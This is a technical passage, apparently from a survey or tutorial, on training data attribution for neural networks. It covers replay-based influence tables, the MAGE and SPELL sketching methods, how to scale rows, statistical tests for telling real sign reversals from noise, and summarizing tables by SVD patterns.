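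Where the method works, it is much more accurate than older ones. In *MAGIC*, its scores for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned with LoRA, reached an LDS of 0.97 when 1% of the data was missing, while the older methods did no better than guessing. These tests kept the data order and the initial parameters fixed, so they measured how one particular model would have changed. The method also needs smooth training, in which a small change in the weights doesn't change the derivatives abruptly, and many standard training setups aren't smooth. If a model's developers released only the final checkpoint, researchers can apply the method only to fine-tuning they run themselves.

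MAGIC can fail completely on long training runs. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a language model with 86 million parameters that learned arithmetic from scratch. The backward vector grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$ over 30,518 steps. Standard 32-bit numbers only go up to about $10^{38}$, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the vector's size kept the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs, close to chance. MAGIC worked much better over windows of 100 steps, with a median LDS of at least 0.86 in each of four windows from a larger model.

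Even if every score in the table is accurate, individual entries may not hold for a second model trained on the same documents. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of training text under different seeds, batch sizes and optimizers, the correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. The same kinds of data still had the most extreme scores across runs.

### Many rows from a few replays

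Chen and colleagues asked how much of the table they could recover with fewer replays than prompts. A replay is linear in its starting vector, so a replay that starts from a weighted sum of query gradients, $Vz$, returns $z^\top Y$, the sum of the table's rows with the same weights. Any such sum, including the average, therefore takes only one replay.

After $B$ replays, $B$ mixes of rows are known. The method estimates each row by its orthogonal projection onto them, which is the combination of the measured vectors that comes closest to the row. Finding it requires the dot product of the unknown row with each measured vector $u$. By the factorization $Y = V^\top J$, that is

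$$Y_q\,u^\top = v_q^\top \left(J u^\top\right)$$

The vector $Ju^\top$ is the rate at which the final parameters shift when every document's weight changes in proportion to its entry in $u$. It is the same for all prompts, and one extra run computes it by forward-mode differentiation, which tracks the shift during training. Chen and colleagues credit this observation to Gunn's *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026). Forward mode does not go back through training, so it needs no saved states and uses little extra memory.

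Each round has four steps:

1. Choose the weights $z$, one per prompt.
2. Run one replay from $Vz$ to get $u = z^\top Y$.
3. Run one forward pass to get $Ju^\top$, and take its dot product with every query gradient.
4. Remove from $u$ the part that earlier measurements already cover, and add to each row's estimate its projection onto the remainder.

For the table of six prompts and five documents in the previous section, a replay of the plain average returns (2, 0, 1.5, 0, −1). The entry for d2 is zero, so projecting any row onto this vector also gives zero for d2. A second replay, with weight 1/6 on each A prompt and −1/6 on each B prompt, returns (0, 6, 1.5, 0, 0). Subtracting this vector from the first gives exactly the row shared by B1, B2 and B3, so two replays recover those three rows in full. The estimates for d2 on the A prompts are also close to the true value of 6, at 7.0 on A1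 and 5.5 on A2 and A3. But the estimates for d3, the specialist, are poor. Its influence of 9 on A1 is estimated as 5.0, and it gets a score of 2.0 on A2 and A3, where it has no influence.

In this example, the projection recovers influence shared by many prompts but spreads influence specific to one prompt across others. A third replay, of A1 alone, would make the table exact, because the table has six rows but only three distinct ones.

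MAGE and SPELL, the two algorithms that Chen and colleagues propose, differ in how they choose the mixes. MAGE is designed to minimize the total squared error over the table. The ideal mixes would follow the table's largest patterns, but these are unknown at that point, so MAGE instead uses the leading eigenvectors, in order, of $V^\top V$, the $k \times k$ matrix of dot products between query gradients. This substitution is reasonable if $J$ roughly preserves those dot products.

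SPELL aims for a high LDS, which counts every prompt equally. Write $\hat{Y}_q$ for the projected row. Chen and colleagues show, with several approximations along the way, that the LDS of a prompt is roughly the fraction of the row's length that survives the projection:

$$\text{LDS}_q \approx \frac{\lVert \hat{Y}_q \rVert}{\lVert Y_q \rVert}$$

SPELL therefore chooses mixes as if every row had length one. The true lengths are unknown, so it estimates them from the part of each row measured so far. A floor at the tenth percentile keeps a row whose length is badly underestimated from dominating the next replay. Early estimates are unreliable, so SPELL chooses mixes the way MAGE does for the first ten rounds, or for the first tenth of the budget if that is longer.

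The tests used an image classifier with 10 million parameters, trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, and a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 chunks of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The score was the loss on a test image for the classifier and the loss on the next word or fragment after a passage for the language model. Chen and colleagues first computed the exact table with one replay per query, then compared methods that used 50 replays for 500 queries. In the table below, an estimate of all zeros would have an error of 1, and the LDS is for removing 1% of the training data.

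| Method | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 LDS | TinyStories error | TinyStories LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| SPELL | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Random mixes | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| MAGE's mixes without the forward pass | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| 50 single queries | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Exact table, 500 replays | 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.995 |

With a tenth of the replays, SPELL reached 37% of the exact table's LDS on CIFAR-10 and 39% on TinyStories. Doubling the budget to 100 replays raised its LDS to 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on TinyStories. MAGE's mixes give a noticeably lower LDS without the forward pass. Removing 5% of the data made little difference on TinyStories, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered SPELL's LDS to 0.27 and the exact table's to 0.78.

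Someone who can run 50 replays could also compute 50 rows exactly and ignore the other prompts. On CIFAR-10, those rows would have an LDS of about 0.91. The average of 0.22 for "50 single queries" then implies roughly 0.15 for the remaining 450. A small exact table looks better for checking whether particular documents reverse sign between particular prompts, while SPELL makes more sense for a rough view of hundreds of prompts.

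### Rows of very different sizes

MAGE has the lowest error while SPELL has the highest LDS because the rows' norms differ greatly. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Chen and colleagues found that the norms spanned 8.6 orders of magnitude, and the quarter of images with the largest norms held 99.2% of the table's squared influence. For 600 TinyStories queries, the norms spanned 7.4 orders of magnitude, and the top quarter held 77%.

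A plain average over such rows mostly reflects the largest ones. If the CIFAR-10 rows were unrelated, 99.2% of the averaged row's squared length would come from 250 images, and the other 750 would barely affect which documents scored high. A document could lower the behavior on all 750 and still get a positive average from a few large entries.

Total squared error has the same blind spot. With 500 replays for the 1,000 images, MAGE's overall error was just 0.0045, but its average error per row, relative to that row's length, was 0.447. Sorting the queries by row norm shows where the trouble lies. These are LDS values with half as many replays as queries:

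| Queries by row norm | CIFAR-10: MAGE | SPELL | Exact | TinyStories: MAGE | SPELL | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Second quarter | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Third quarter | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Largest quarter | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The exact scores predict retraining almost as well for the smallest rows as for the largest, so a small row norm doesn't mean that the row is noise. The training data affect those predictions only slightly but predictably, and MAGE misses most of that effect.

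Query-gradient norms can be used to predict whether a few prompts will dominate. Their rank correlation with the row norms was 0.999 on CIFAR-10 and 0.996 on TinyStories. Chen and colleagues leave open why the rankings agree so closely, but the wide spread in gradient norms is probably part of the reason. When query gradients differ by factors of millions, $J$ would have to stretch some directions vastly more than others to change the order. The gradients are available before the first replay, so sorting their norms takes almost no extra computation.

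The choice of behavior score probably accounts for much of the spread. The gradient of a loss shrinks toward zero as the model becomes certain of the right answer, and a good classifier is nearly certain about many images. The gradient of a difference between two log-probabilities doesn't shrink in this way, so its row norms may well vary less. With judge-weighted replies, the norm also depends on how much the judge's scores happen to differ within the sample. Other dispositions may not have a spread of eight orders of magnitude, but it would still be a mistake to average the rows without checking their norms.

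### Choosing a scale for the rows

Raw rows show how much a document would change the behavior score on each prompt, in the units of that score. They are the right choice for predicting what happens after removing a document, or for estimating the effect on the average score. In both cases, a prompt that the data barely affect should count for little.

Dividing each row by its norm gives it unit length, so it shows how a prompt's influence is distributed over the documents regardless of its total size. The dot product of two such rows is their cosine similarity, so this scale suits comparisons between profiles. Normalizing also gives each prompt a similar weight in an average, but it gives a row that is mostly estimation error the same length as a reliable one. The exact rows in the CIFAR-10 and TinyStories tests were reliable even when small, but approximate ones may not be.

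Ruis and colleagues used a third scale because their replies differed in length and predictability. They divided each row by the information content of the reply, $-\log p(\text{reply} \mid \text{prompt})$, measured in nats (natural-log units). The result is the change in log-probability per nat of reply, which can be used to compare how much a document matters to different replies, given how much there was to predict in each. The scale is unreliable when the model is almost certain of a reply, because the divisor is then close to zero. It also has no obvious version for a score that contrasts two replies.

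The choice can decide the sign of an average. Suppose prompt P has a reply of 200 nats and prompt Q has one of 4 nats, and only two documents have any influence:

| | Document 1 | Document 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P, raw | 6 | −8 |
| Q, raw | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| **Average of raw rows** | **3.15** | **−3.8** |
| P, unit length | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Q, unit length | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Average of unit-length rows** | **0.6** | **0** |
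| P, per nat | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Q, per nat | 0.075 | 0.1 |
| **Average per nat** | **0.0525** | **0.03** |

Document 2 appears to suppress the behavior, have no effect on it, or support it, depending on the scale. Its two entries keep the same signs at every scale.

Some methods rescale the documents as well. Paulo and colleagues often used the cosine similarity between gradients, which divides each entry by the norms of the query gradient and the document gradient. Dividing by the document norm changes the ranking of documents within a row, so documents with large gradients no longer dominate. Pan and colleagues got a better LDS from correlations between losses than from covariances. That gain must come from rescaling the documents, because multiplying a whole row by a positive number leaves its LDS unchanged.

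Unlike rescaling, subtracting a row's mean can change the sign of an influence. If three documents have influences of 5, 3 and 1 on a prompt, all three raise the behavior. Subtracting the mean gives 2, 0 and −2, so the third document appears to lower it. Like the standardized scores described earlier, these numbers can't show whether a document helps on one prompt and hurts on another, because the zero point has moved by a different amount in each row. Answering that question requires keeping the row means, though the rows can still be rescaled if necessary.

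Subtracting the row means changes little if they are close to zero, which can be roughly checked with random removals. By the linear estimate, removing a random fifth of the documents changes a prompt's score by about minus one fifth of its row sum. When Paulo and colleagues did this, the misalignment rate barely changed, which suggests that the average row had a mean near zero. Individual prompts' rows could still have sizable positive and negative means that cancel across the 44 prompts.

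## Telling a real reversal of sign from noise

An influence table usually contains many minus signs even if no document lowers the behavior on any prompt. Suppose a document raises the behavior on all 44 prompts in the study by Paulo and colleagues by the same amount, half of $\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in one entry. If the noise is normally distributed, each entry has a $\Phi(-0.5)$, or 31%, chance of being negative, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. About 14 of the 44 entries will have the wrong sign. The chance that the document's column has no minus signs is about one in 11 million.

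The average is much more reliable. If the noise is independent across prompts, the average has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{44}$, or $0.15\sigma$, so the true effect is 3.3 standard errors above zero. But deviations from the average account for about $43\sigma^2$ of the column's $55\sigma^2$ sum of squares, even though the true deviations are all zero. The number of mixed-sign columns and the size of the deviations are hard to interpret until the noise is known.

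### How noise imitates a reversal

The 3.3 figure holds only if the noise is independent, which it isn't in real tables. All the entries in a column use the same estimate of how the document shifts the parameters. If that estimate is off by a vector $\delta$, the entry for a prompt with query gradient $v_q$ is off by $v_q^\top \delta$. Prompts with similar query gradients therefore get similar errors, and the errors have opposite signs when the gradients are opposed. All the rows also come from the same trained model, so they share its peculiarities.

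If the errors on any two prompts have correlation $\rho$, the variance of an average over $k$ prompts is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl(1 + (k-1)\rho\bigr)$$

A correlation of just 0.1 raises the standard error in the example from $0.15\sigma$ to $0.35\sigma$, so the average is only 1.4 standard errors above zero.

Suppose 15 of the prompts resemble each other, such as questions about medical emergencies, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The document still raises the behavior by $0.5\sigma$ on each prompt. The chance that their average score is $-0.6\sigma$ or lower is about one in 15, compared with about one in 100,000 if the errors were independent. In a training set of 5,900 such documents, nearly 400 would seem to suppress the behavior on the group as a whole.

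### Sources of noise

"True influence" here means the average over training runs. This average misses any effect a document has on how much the runs differ. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) look for documents that drastically change the distribution of outcomes without necessarily changing its mean.

Each source of noise needs its own kind of replicate:

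| Source | Replicate that exposes it | Where the error is shared |
|---|---|---|
| Initial parameters and data order | Retrain with a new seed | Across the whole table |
| Sampled replies and judge scores | Sample new replies from the same model | Within one row |
| Random steps in the attribution method | Recompute with new random projections or curvature samples | Across the whole table |
| Curvature approximation | Use a different approximation | Across the whole table |

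Data order alone can change influence scores a lot. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits and swapped the order of the first two images of one class. The first image scored high when it came early in training and much lower when it came later. Researchers can separate the effect of data order from that of the initial parameters by training with every combination of the two, as Paulo and colleagues did in their filtering experiments with four initializations and three data orders.

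Noise from sampling replies is independent across prompts, so it is unlikely to produce a false reversal across a whole group of them. But it changes the query gradient used to score every document on a prompt, so one unrepresentative sample of ten replies can give many documents the wrong sign on that prompt.

The curvature approximation, by contrast, introduces a systematic error. The error recurs with every new seed, so agreement between seeds can't rule it out. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) notes that some of the approximations in K-FAC and EK-FAC are specific to their original use in optimization. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three treatments of the curvature, including leaving it out. They used K-FAC without the extra correction that turns it into EK-FAC, because in their experience the correction didn't clearly improve attribution. If an entry changes sign between reasonable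 approximations, its sign is uncertain even if every seed agrees.

### How large the noise is

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested how often the effect of one training image can be distinguished from training noise. They trained small image classifiers on 150 images of handwritten digits or 500 images from CIFAR-10. They retrained each classifier with and without each training image, using ten runs and the last five checkpoints of each run, and did a t-test for every pair of training and test images.

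The p-values averaged 0.331 on the digits and 0.692 on CIFAR-10 when the runs had different initial parameters, and 0.025 and 0.487 when only the data order varied. Larger models had higher p-values. On the digits, a vision transformer fine-tuned with LoRA averaged 0.786 even with fixed initial parameters. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that pairs with a clear effect are rare, though such pairs appeared in most of the experiments.

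The p-values are hard to interpret on their own. If no image had any effect and the test were exact, they would average 0.5, so a value of 0.692 suggests that the test is miscalibrated. Comparisons between settings are more informative. On the digits, scores based on the cosine similarity of gradients had an average p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the actual effects of removing an image, which shows that a score can be far more repeatable than the effect it is supposed to estimate.

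Vary and colleagues have since measured training noise on larger models. They retrained each model on 300 or 400 random halves of its data, with 20 or 40 seeds per half, and divided the variance due to the seed by the variance due to the data. The median ratio was 3.43 for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained from scratch, 0.19 for the language model BERT fine-tuned on a question-answering task, and 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning a pretrained model seems much less noisy than training from scratch, at least in these three cases.

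Those ratios compare noise with the effect of exchanging half the training set, and a single document has a much smaller effect. If document effects simply add up, the variance between random halves of $n$ documents is about $n/4$ times the variance of the individual effects. The GPT-2 training set had 4,656 chunks, so on that assumption the noise in one retraining is about 21 times the effect of a typical chunk. Measuring that effect with a standard error of half its size would take roughly 3,600 runs with the chunk and as many without it, unless the paired runs share much of their noise.

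Influence estimates avoid much of this noise by working within one run, but they may describe only that run. Lee and colleagues found almost no correlation between rankings from different runs, while Paulo and colleagues' scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 between seeds. Even high agreement between averages doesn't show that the individual entries agree.

### Repeating the table

Testing for reversals starts with computing the table several times, with a new training seed and new replies each time. The estimate for each entry is its mean over $m$ replicates, which has standard error $s/\sqrt{m}$, where $s$ is the entry's standard deviation across replicates. For a 95% interval to exclude zero, the estimate must be more than 4.3 standard errors from zero with three replicates, or 2.2 with twelve.

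Pooling variance estimates helps when there are few replicates. Vary and colleagues averaged the noise variance over all their data subsets, which let them correct the LDS reasonably accurately with only two seeds per subset. In an influence table, one could average $s^2$ over the documents in a row if the noise is about equally large for all of them.

For a group of prompts, the standard error should come from averaging the group's entries within each replicate and then measuring how much those averages vary between replicates. This includes any error the prompts share, because shared error moves the whole group average. A standard error based on the spread between prompts would miss it.

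### Correlating the deviations

The next step is to check whether the disagreement between prompts is repeatable. The check uses two replicates, subtracting each document's mean from its column in both and then correlating the two sets of deviations across documents. Correlating one row (prompt) at a time keeps rows with large norms from dominating.

Correlating the raw entries doesn't test whether prompts really disagree, because the correlation can be high even when they don't. Suppose each document has the same influence on every prompt, but true influence varies between documents with a standard deviation of $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each entry. The raw rows of two replicates would have a correlation of $4/(4+1)$, or 0.8. The deviations from each document's mean across prompts would have a correlation of about zero.

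If the deviations have correlation $r$ between single replicates, the share of real variation in their average over $m$ replicates is

$$\frac{m\,r}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.2$ and twelve replicates, that share is 75%. The formula assumes that noise is independent across replicates. Reusing the same sampled replies breaks this assumption and makes $r$ too high.

Repeatable deviations don't have to be reversals, so the signs need tests of their own.

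### The local false sign rate

Stephens (2016), in *False discovery rates*, defines the local false sign rate as the probability, given the data, of getting an effect's sign wrong if forced to call it positive or negative:

$$\text{lfsr} = \min\bigl[\Pr(\beta \ge 0 \mid \text{data}),\ \Pr(\beta \le 0 \mid \text{data})\bigr]$$

If an effect has a 95% chance of being negative, a 3% chance of being zero and a 2% chance of being positive, the best guess is negative and the rate is 5%.

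These probabilities depend on how large the true effects tend to be. In the simplest model, true effects follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. An estimate $\hat{y}$ with standard error $s$ then has

$$\text{lfsr} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\hat{y}|}{s}\cdot\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + s^2}}\right)$$

An entry two standard errors from zero has a false sign rate of about 2% if $\tau$ is much larger than $s$. The rate rises to 8% if they are equal and to 19% if $\tau$ is half of $s$, so even an apparently significant entry often has the wrong sign when most real effects are smaller than the noise.

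Stephens uses all the estimates together to fit a flexible distribution of effects with a single peak, normally at zero. A peak at zero would be wrong for the document in the 44-prompt example, because it would move an entry of $-\sigma$ toward zero but leave it negative, while the evidence from the other prompts suggests that it should be positive. Stephens's software can also estimate the peak's location, so one could fit each document's column separately, although 44 entries are few for that.

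The method also assumes normal errors, known standard errors and independent estimates, and Stephens notes that independence is hard to relax. A genetics tool called mash is designed for this situation and jointly analyzes each gene variant's effects under many conditions. *Disease-associated loci share properties with response eQTLs under common environmental exposures* applies mash to 28 combinations of cell type and treatment. It uses about 100,000 pairs of genes and variants to estimate how noise is correlated between conditions, then estimates the effects. The same approach could handle shared noise in an influence table, with documents in place of variants and prompts in place of conditions.

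Calling a document mixed-sign requires getting the signs of two entries right, one positive and one negative. If their false sign rates are 3% and 4%, the chance that both signs are right is at least 93%, provided the model behind the rates is correct.

### The Gail–Simon test

Medical researchers face the same question when a treatment seems to help some patients and harm others. They call it a qualitative interaction when the effect differs in direction between groups, and a quantitative interaction when it differs only in size. In 1985, Gail and Simon published a test for qualitative interactions. Its null hypothesis is that no two groups have effects of opposite sign.

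Let $D_j$ be the estimated effect in group $j$ and $s_j$ its standard error. Add up the squared standardized effects separately for each sign:

$$Q^+ = \sum_{D_j > 0} \frac{D_j^2}{s_j^2}, \qquad Q^- = \sum_{D_j < 0} \frac{D_j^2}{s_j^2}$$

The test statistic is the smaller of the two, so a large value requires strong evidence in both directions. Held (2024), in *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon*, gives code for the p-value with $G$ groups, which is

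$$p = \sum_{h=1}^{G-1} \binom{G-1}{h}\,\frac{1}{2^{G-1}}\,\Pr\bigl(\chi^2_h > \min(Q^+, Q^-)\bigr)$$

where $\chi^2_h$ is a chi-square variable with $h$ degrees of freedom.

Suppose a document's average influence on refusal is +0.9 on dangerous requests, with a standard error of 0.3, and −0.5 on harmless ones, with a standard error of 0.25. Then $Q^+ = 9$ and $Q^- = 4$. With two groups, the p-value is half the chi-square tail beyond 4, or 0.023. An ordinary test of whether the two effects differ gives a p-value of about 0.0003, because showing that two effects differ is easier than showing that they have opposite signs.

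Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996), in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, list Gail and Simon's data from four groups of patients. Measured as differences in the share of patients free of disease after three years, the effects were 0.163, −0.114, −0.047 and −0.151. The standardized effects give $Q^+ = 4.3$ and $Q^- = 10.9$, for a p-value of 0.088. When the effects are measured as log relative hazards, their signs are the same but the p-value is 0.030. Changing the scale can therefore change the strength of the evidence for a reversal even when the signs stay the same.

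The test misses many real reversals. Boos and colleagues consider a trial with ten hospitals that is large enough to detect the average effect 80% of the time. If two of the hospitals have an effect of the same size as the average but in the opposite direction, the test detects the reversal at most 35% of the time. In simulations of six patterns with real reversals, its detection rate ranged from 4% to 76%, and exceeded 50% only for the two patterns with large effects in both directions. A high p-value is therefore weak evidence that a document's influence has the same sign on every prompt.

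A change of sign in the estimates can also mean very little. *Detecting Qualitative Interaction* (Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles, 2014) discusses a trial of cooling patients during surgery for brain aneurysms. Cooling raised the share of good outcomes from 57% to 69% in men but lowered it from 66% to 64% in women. The difference in effect between the sexes had a p-value of 0.03, but the Gail–Simon test, which tests for a reversal of sign, gave a p-value above 0.2 because the estimated effect in women was so close to zero. The studies it reviews recommend testing for any difference in effect first and using few groups.

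The Gail–Simon test assumes normal estimates with known standard errors. The standard errors in the refusal example are estimated from twelve replicates, so the p-value should come from a t-distribution, which raises it from 0.023 to 0.035. The test also assumes that the groups' estimates are independent, but estimates from the same training runs are correlated. This can cause false alarms with three or more groups, but not with two, because each of the two has to pass its own one-sided test, which the correlation doesn't affect.

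Choosing the groups from the signs in the same table invalidates the test. If the negative entries for the document in the 44-prompt example were put in one group and the positive entries in the other, the negative group would average about $-0.64\sigma$. A Gail–Simon test that assumes independent noise would then give a p-value of about 0.009, even though the document raises the behavior equally on every prompt.

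### Correcting for the number of documents

Testing 5,900 documents at the 5% level could produce up to 295 false reversals. The Bonferroni correction divides the cutoff by the number of tests, which limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. With two groups of prompts, both averages would then have to be at least 4.3 standard errors from zero, and further if the standard errors are estimated from only a few replicates.

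Researchers looking for candidates to study further can usually tolerate some false positives, so they can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. If 100 of the 5,900 documents pass at a limit of 5%, the cutoff is $0.05 \times 100/5{,}900$, or about 0.0008, which corresponds to 3.1 standard errors in each direction. The procedure assumes that the tests are independent or positively dependent.

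Yu and Hoff (2018), in *Adaptive Sign Error Control*, point out that controlling false discoveries doesn't explicitly control errors in sign, and propose two procedures that do. A simpler way is to average the local false sign rates over a list of entries, which estimates the share with the wrong sign. If the average over 200 entries is 5%, about ten of them should have the wrong sign.

One bad sample of replies can affect the scores of thousands of documents on the same prompt, so false reversals caused by this shared noise often occur together. A good safeguard is to choose the documents and groups of prompts using half of the replicates and test them on the other half, which also leaves fewer tests to correct for. This doesn't catch errors that every replicate repeats, such as those from the curvature approximation. Only retraining without the chosen documents can reveal those.

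## Summarizing the table by a few shared patterns

Testing entries one at a time takes many replicates, and a table with dozens of rows and thousands of columns is hard to read even if every entry is exact. But if groups of documents affect the same groups of prompts, a few shared patterns may describe most of the table. The singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the patterns that describe it best.

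### Prompt weights and document weights

The SVD writes the influence matrix as a sum of patterns:

$$Y = \sum_j \sigma_j\, a_j b_j^\top$$

The vector $a_j$ has one weight per prompt, and $b_j$ has one weight per document. Each vector has length one and is at right angles to the corresponding vectors of the other patterns. The singular value $\sigma_j$ gives the pattern's size, and the largest comes first. Pattern $j$ contributes $\sigma_j$ times the prompt's weight times the document's weight to each entry. A document with a positive weight therefore raises the behavior on prompts with positive weights and lowers it on prompts with negative ones. Reversing every sign in both vectors leaves these contributions unchanged.

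The squared singular values add up to the sum of the table's squared entries, so dividing a pattern's squared singular value by that sum gives its share of the table's squared influence. The first $r$ patterns give the smallest squared error possible with $r$ patterns.

A pattern's document weights are different from the training weights $w_i$, but the two are connected. If each document's training weight changes by a small step $\varepsilon$ times its weight in pattern $j$, the behavior scores change by

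$$Y\,(\varepsilon\, b_j) = \varepsilon\,\sigma_j\, a_j$$

Each pattern is therefore a prediction about retraining: reweight the documents this way, and the prompts will move that way.

The calculation takes little compute when there are few prompts. The prompt weights $a_j$ are the eigenvectors of $YY^\top$, which for 44 prompts is a 44 × 44 table of dot products between the rows of $Y$. The document weights are then $b_j = Y^\top a_j/\sigma_j$.

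An average over prompts fixes the prompt weights in advance, at the same value for every prompt. Of pattern $j$'s squared influence, it keeps the share

$$\frac{1}{k}\Bigl(\sum_{q} a_{qj}\Bigr)^2$$

The share is 1 if all the prompt weights are equal and 0 if they sum to zero. A pattern whose prompt weights have both signs can therefore be the largest in the table and still contribute almost nothing to the average.

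### The six-prompt example

The refusal table from earlier, with three dangerous requests (A1 to A3) and three harmless questions (B1 to B3), has three patterns:

| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared singular value | 235 | 71 | 21 |
| Share of the total of 327 | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| Weight of A1 | 0.57 | 0.80 | −0.21 |
| Weight of A2 and A3, each | 0.37 | −0.11 | 0.59 |
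| Weight of B1 to B3, each | −0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Weight of d1 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Weight of d2 | 0.94 | −0.32 | 0.11 |
| Weight of d3 | 0.33 | 0.85 | −0.41 |
| Weight of d4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight of d5 | −0.01 | −0.19 | −0.41 |
| Share kept by the average | 0.8% | 42% | 58% |

The first pattern contrasts the A prompts with the B prompts and consists mostly of d2, the document that teaches the model to tell them apart. This pattern accounts for 72% of the squared influence, while the average accounts for 13%. A step of 0.1 along the pattern's document weights raises refusal by 0.87 on A1 and by 0.57 on A2 and A3, and lowers it by 0.56 on each B prompt, so average refusal rises by only 0.06.

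Retraining experiments on images have found trade-offs of this kind. *Datamodels* (2022) trained many CIFAR-10 classifiers on random halves of the data. For each image, it then fitted a regression that predicts the classifier's margin (its confidence in the right label) from which training images were present. The regression weights form the image's influence profile. After scaling the profiles to unit length, the study extracted their main patterns and picked three of the top 50 at random. For each pattern, it removed the training images with the most positive weights and retrained. The margin fell on the 100 test images at the positive end of the pattern and rose on the 100 at the negative end, but barely changed over the whole test set. Removing the training images with the most negative weights had the opposite effect on the two groups.

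Patterns don't come with labels, so someone has to guess what a pattern's prompts have in common and then test the guess. In *ModelDiff*, Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) compared image classifiers trained with and without data augmentation (training on randomly cropped and flipped copies). They took each test image's profile under one procedure, removed the part that lay along its profile under the other, and looked for patterns in what remained. One pattern picked out pictures of spiders on webs. To check whether webs were the common feature, they pasted a web onto random images. Confidence that the image showed a spider rose by 15% in the classifiers trained with augmentation and by only 1% in the others.

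### Does a real table have few patterns?

A few patterns may be enough to summarize the table. All rows share the factor $J$ in $Y = V^\top J$, so if the gradients of 44 prompts lie close to five directions, five patterns will probably describe most of the table. Prompts that measure the same disposition plausibly share gradient directions, because answering them should use many of the same parts of the model.

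The exact tables that Chen and colleagues computed make it possible to test the idea, though on other kinds of query. For 500 CIFAR-10 images, the first 50 patterns left a relative error of 0.45. Squaring that gives the share of squared influence they missed, about 20%, so a tenth of the patterns recovered 80%. With 100 patterns the picture is more complicated:

| | CIFAR-10 | TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
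| Squared influence recovered by 100 patterns | 98% | 74% |
| LDS of those 100 patterns | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| LDS of 100 patterns computed from unit-length rows | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| LDS of the exact table | 0.91 | 0.995 |

On CIFAR-10, 100 patterns reproduce nearly all of the squared influence but predict the results of retraining poorly for the typical image. As with MAGE, this is because copying the largest rows recovers almost all of the squared influence, whether or not the images have anything in common.

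Scaling every row to unit length removes that advantage, and the LDS then reaches 0.52. If the 500 rows were completely unrelated, 100 patterns could capture only a fifth of their total squared length. Chen and colleagues approximate a prompt's LDS as proportional to the fraction of its row's length that the patterns preserve, so for unrelated rows the LDS would be at most about $\sqrt{0.2} \times 0.91 = 0.41$. The same calculation gives 0.45 for TinyStories, where the measured value is 0.61. The rows do share patterns, but far fewer than one would expect from the 98%.

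In *Datamodels*, the first 500 patterns explained only half the variation among the unit-length profiles of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Since 500 is 1% of the possible patterns, the profiles share much more than unrelated rows would, but 500 is still far more than a handful. In the same comparison, about ten directions captured at least 90% of the variation in a network's internal representation of the images.

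All these queries are varied test items, either pictures of ten kinds of object or the next word in hundreds of different stories. A set of prompts that measures one disposition with the same contrast each time could well need fewer patterns. These results can't settle whether it does, but they show that checking this requires rows of equal length.

### Removing means and scaling rows

The first choice is whether to subtract each document's prompt-averaged score from its column. Standard software for principal component analysis (PCA), which is an SVD of centered data, does this automatically when prompts are in rows. The subtraction leaves only deviations from the averages, so the prompt weights of every remaining pattern sum to zero. In the six-prompt example, it reduces the total from 327 to 283.5 and the number of patterns from three to two. The first pattern still contrasts A with B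 and now accounts for 82% of the total.

Centering is the right choice for studying how prompts disagree, because it stops a large shared effect from dominating the first pattern. Measuring how much the average leaves out requires keeping the means in the table.

Whether to scale the rows depends on the purpose, as it does for averages. Raw rows give the patterns that move the behavior scores most, and unit-length rows give the patterns that most prompts share. In the example, the rows have similar lengths, and scaling them raises the first pattern's share only from 72% to 79%. With very unequal rows, the first pattern from the raw rows may mostly reflect one prompt. A quick check for this is $1/\sum_q a_{qj}^4$, which is 1 if a single prompt has all the weight and $k$ if the weights are equal in size. It is 5.1 for the first pattern in the example, so nearly all six prompts contribute to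 that pattern.

### When the method creates the pattern

If the first pattern affects all prompts alike, the average may be a good summary, or the attribution method may be giving every prompt the same ranking of documents. Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, found several cases of identical rankings among methods that trace generated music back to training songs.

The first comparison covered four methods on a model that writes piano music, where LDS values were available. The most accurate method, TRAK, had an LDS of 0.318, and its first pattern held 5% of the squared scores. The least accurate had an LDS of 0.089, and its first pattern held 15%. The other two fell in between on both measures, and the one with the higher LDS had the smaller share. Four methods are too few to establish a rule, but the direction makes sense, since a method whose scores don't depend on the query can't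 predict how responses differ between queries.

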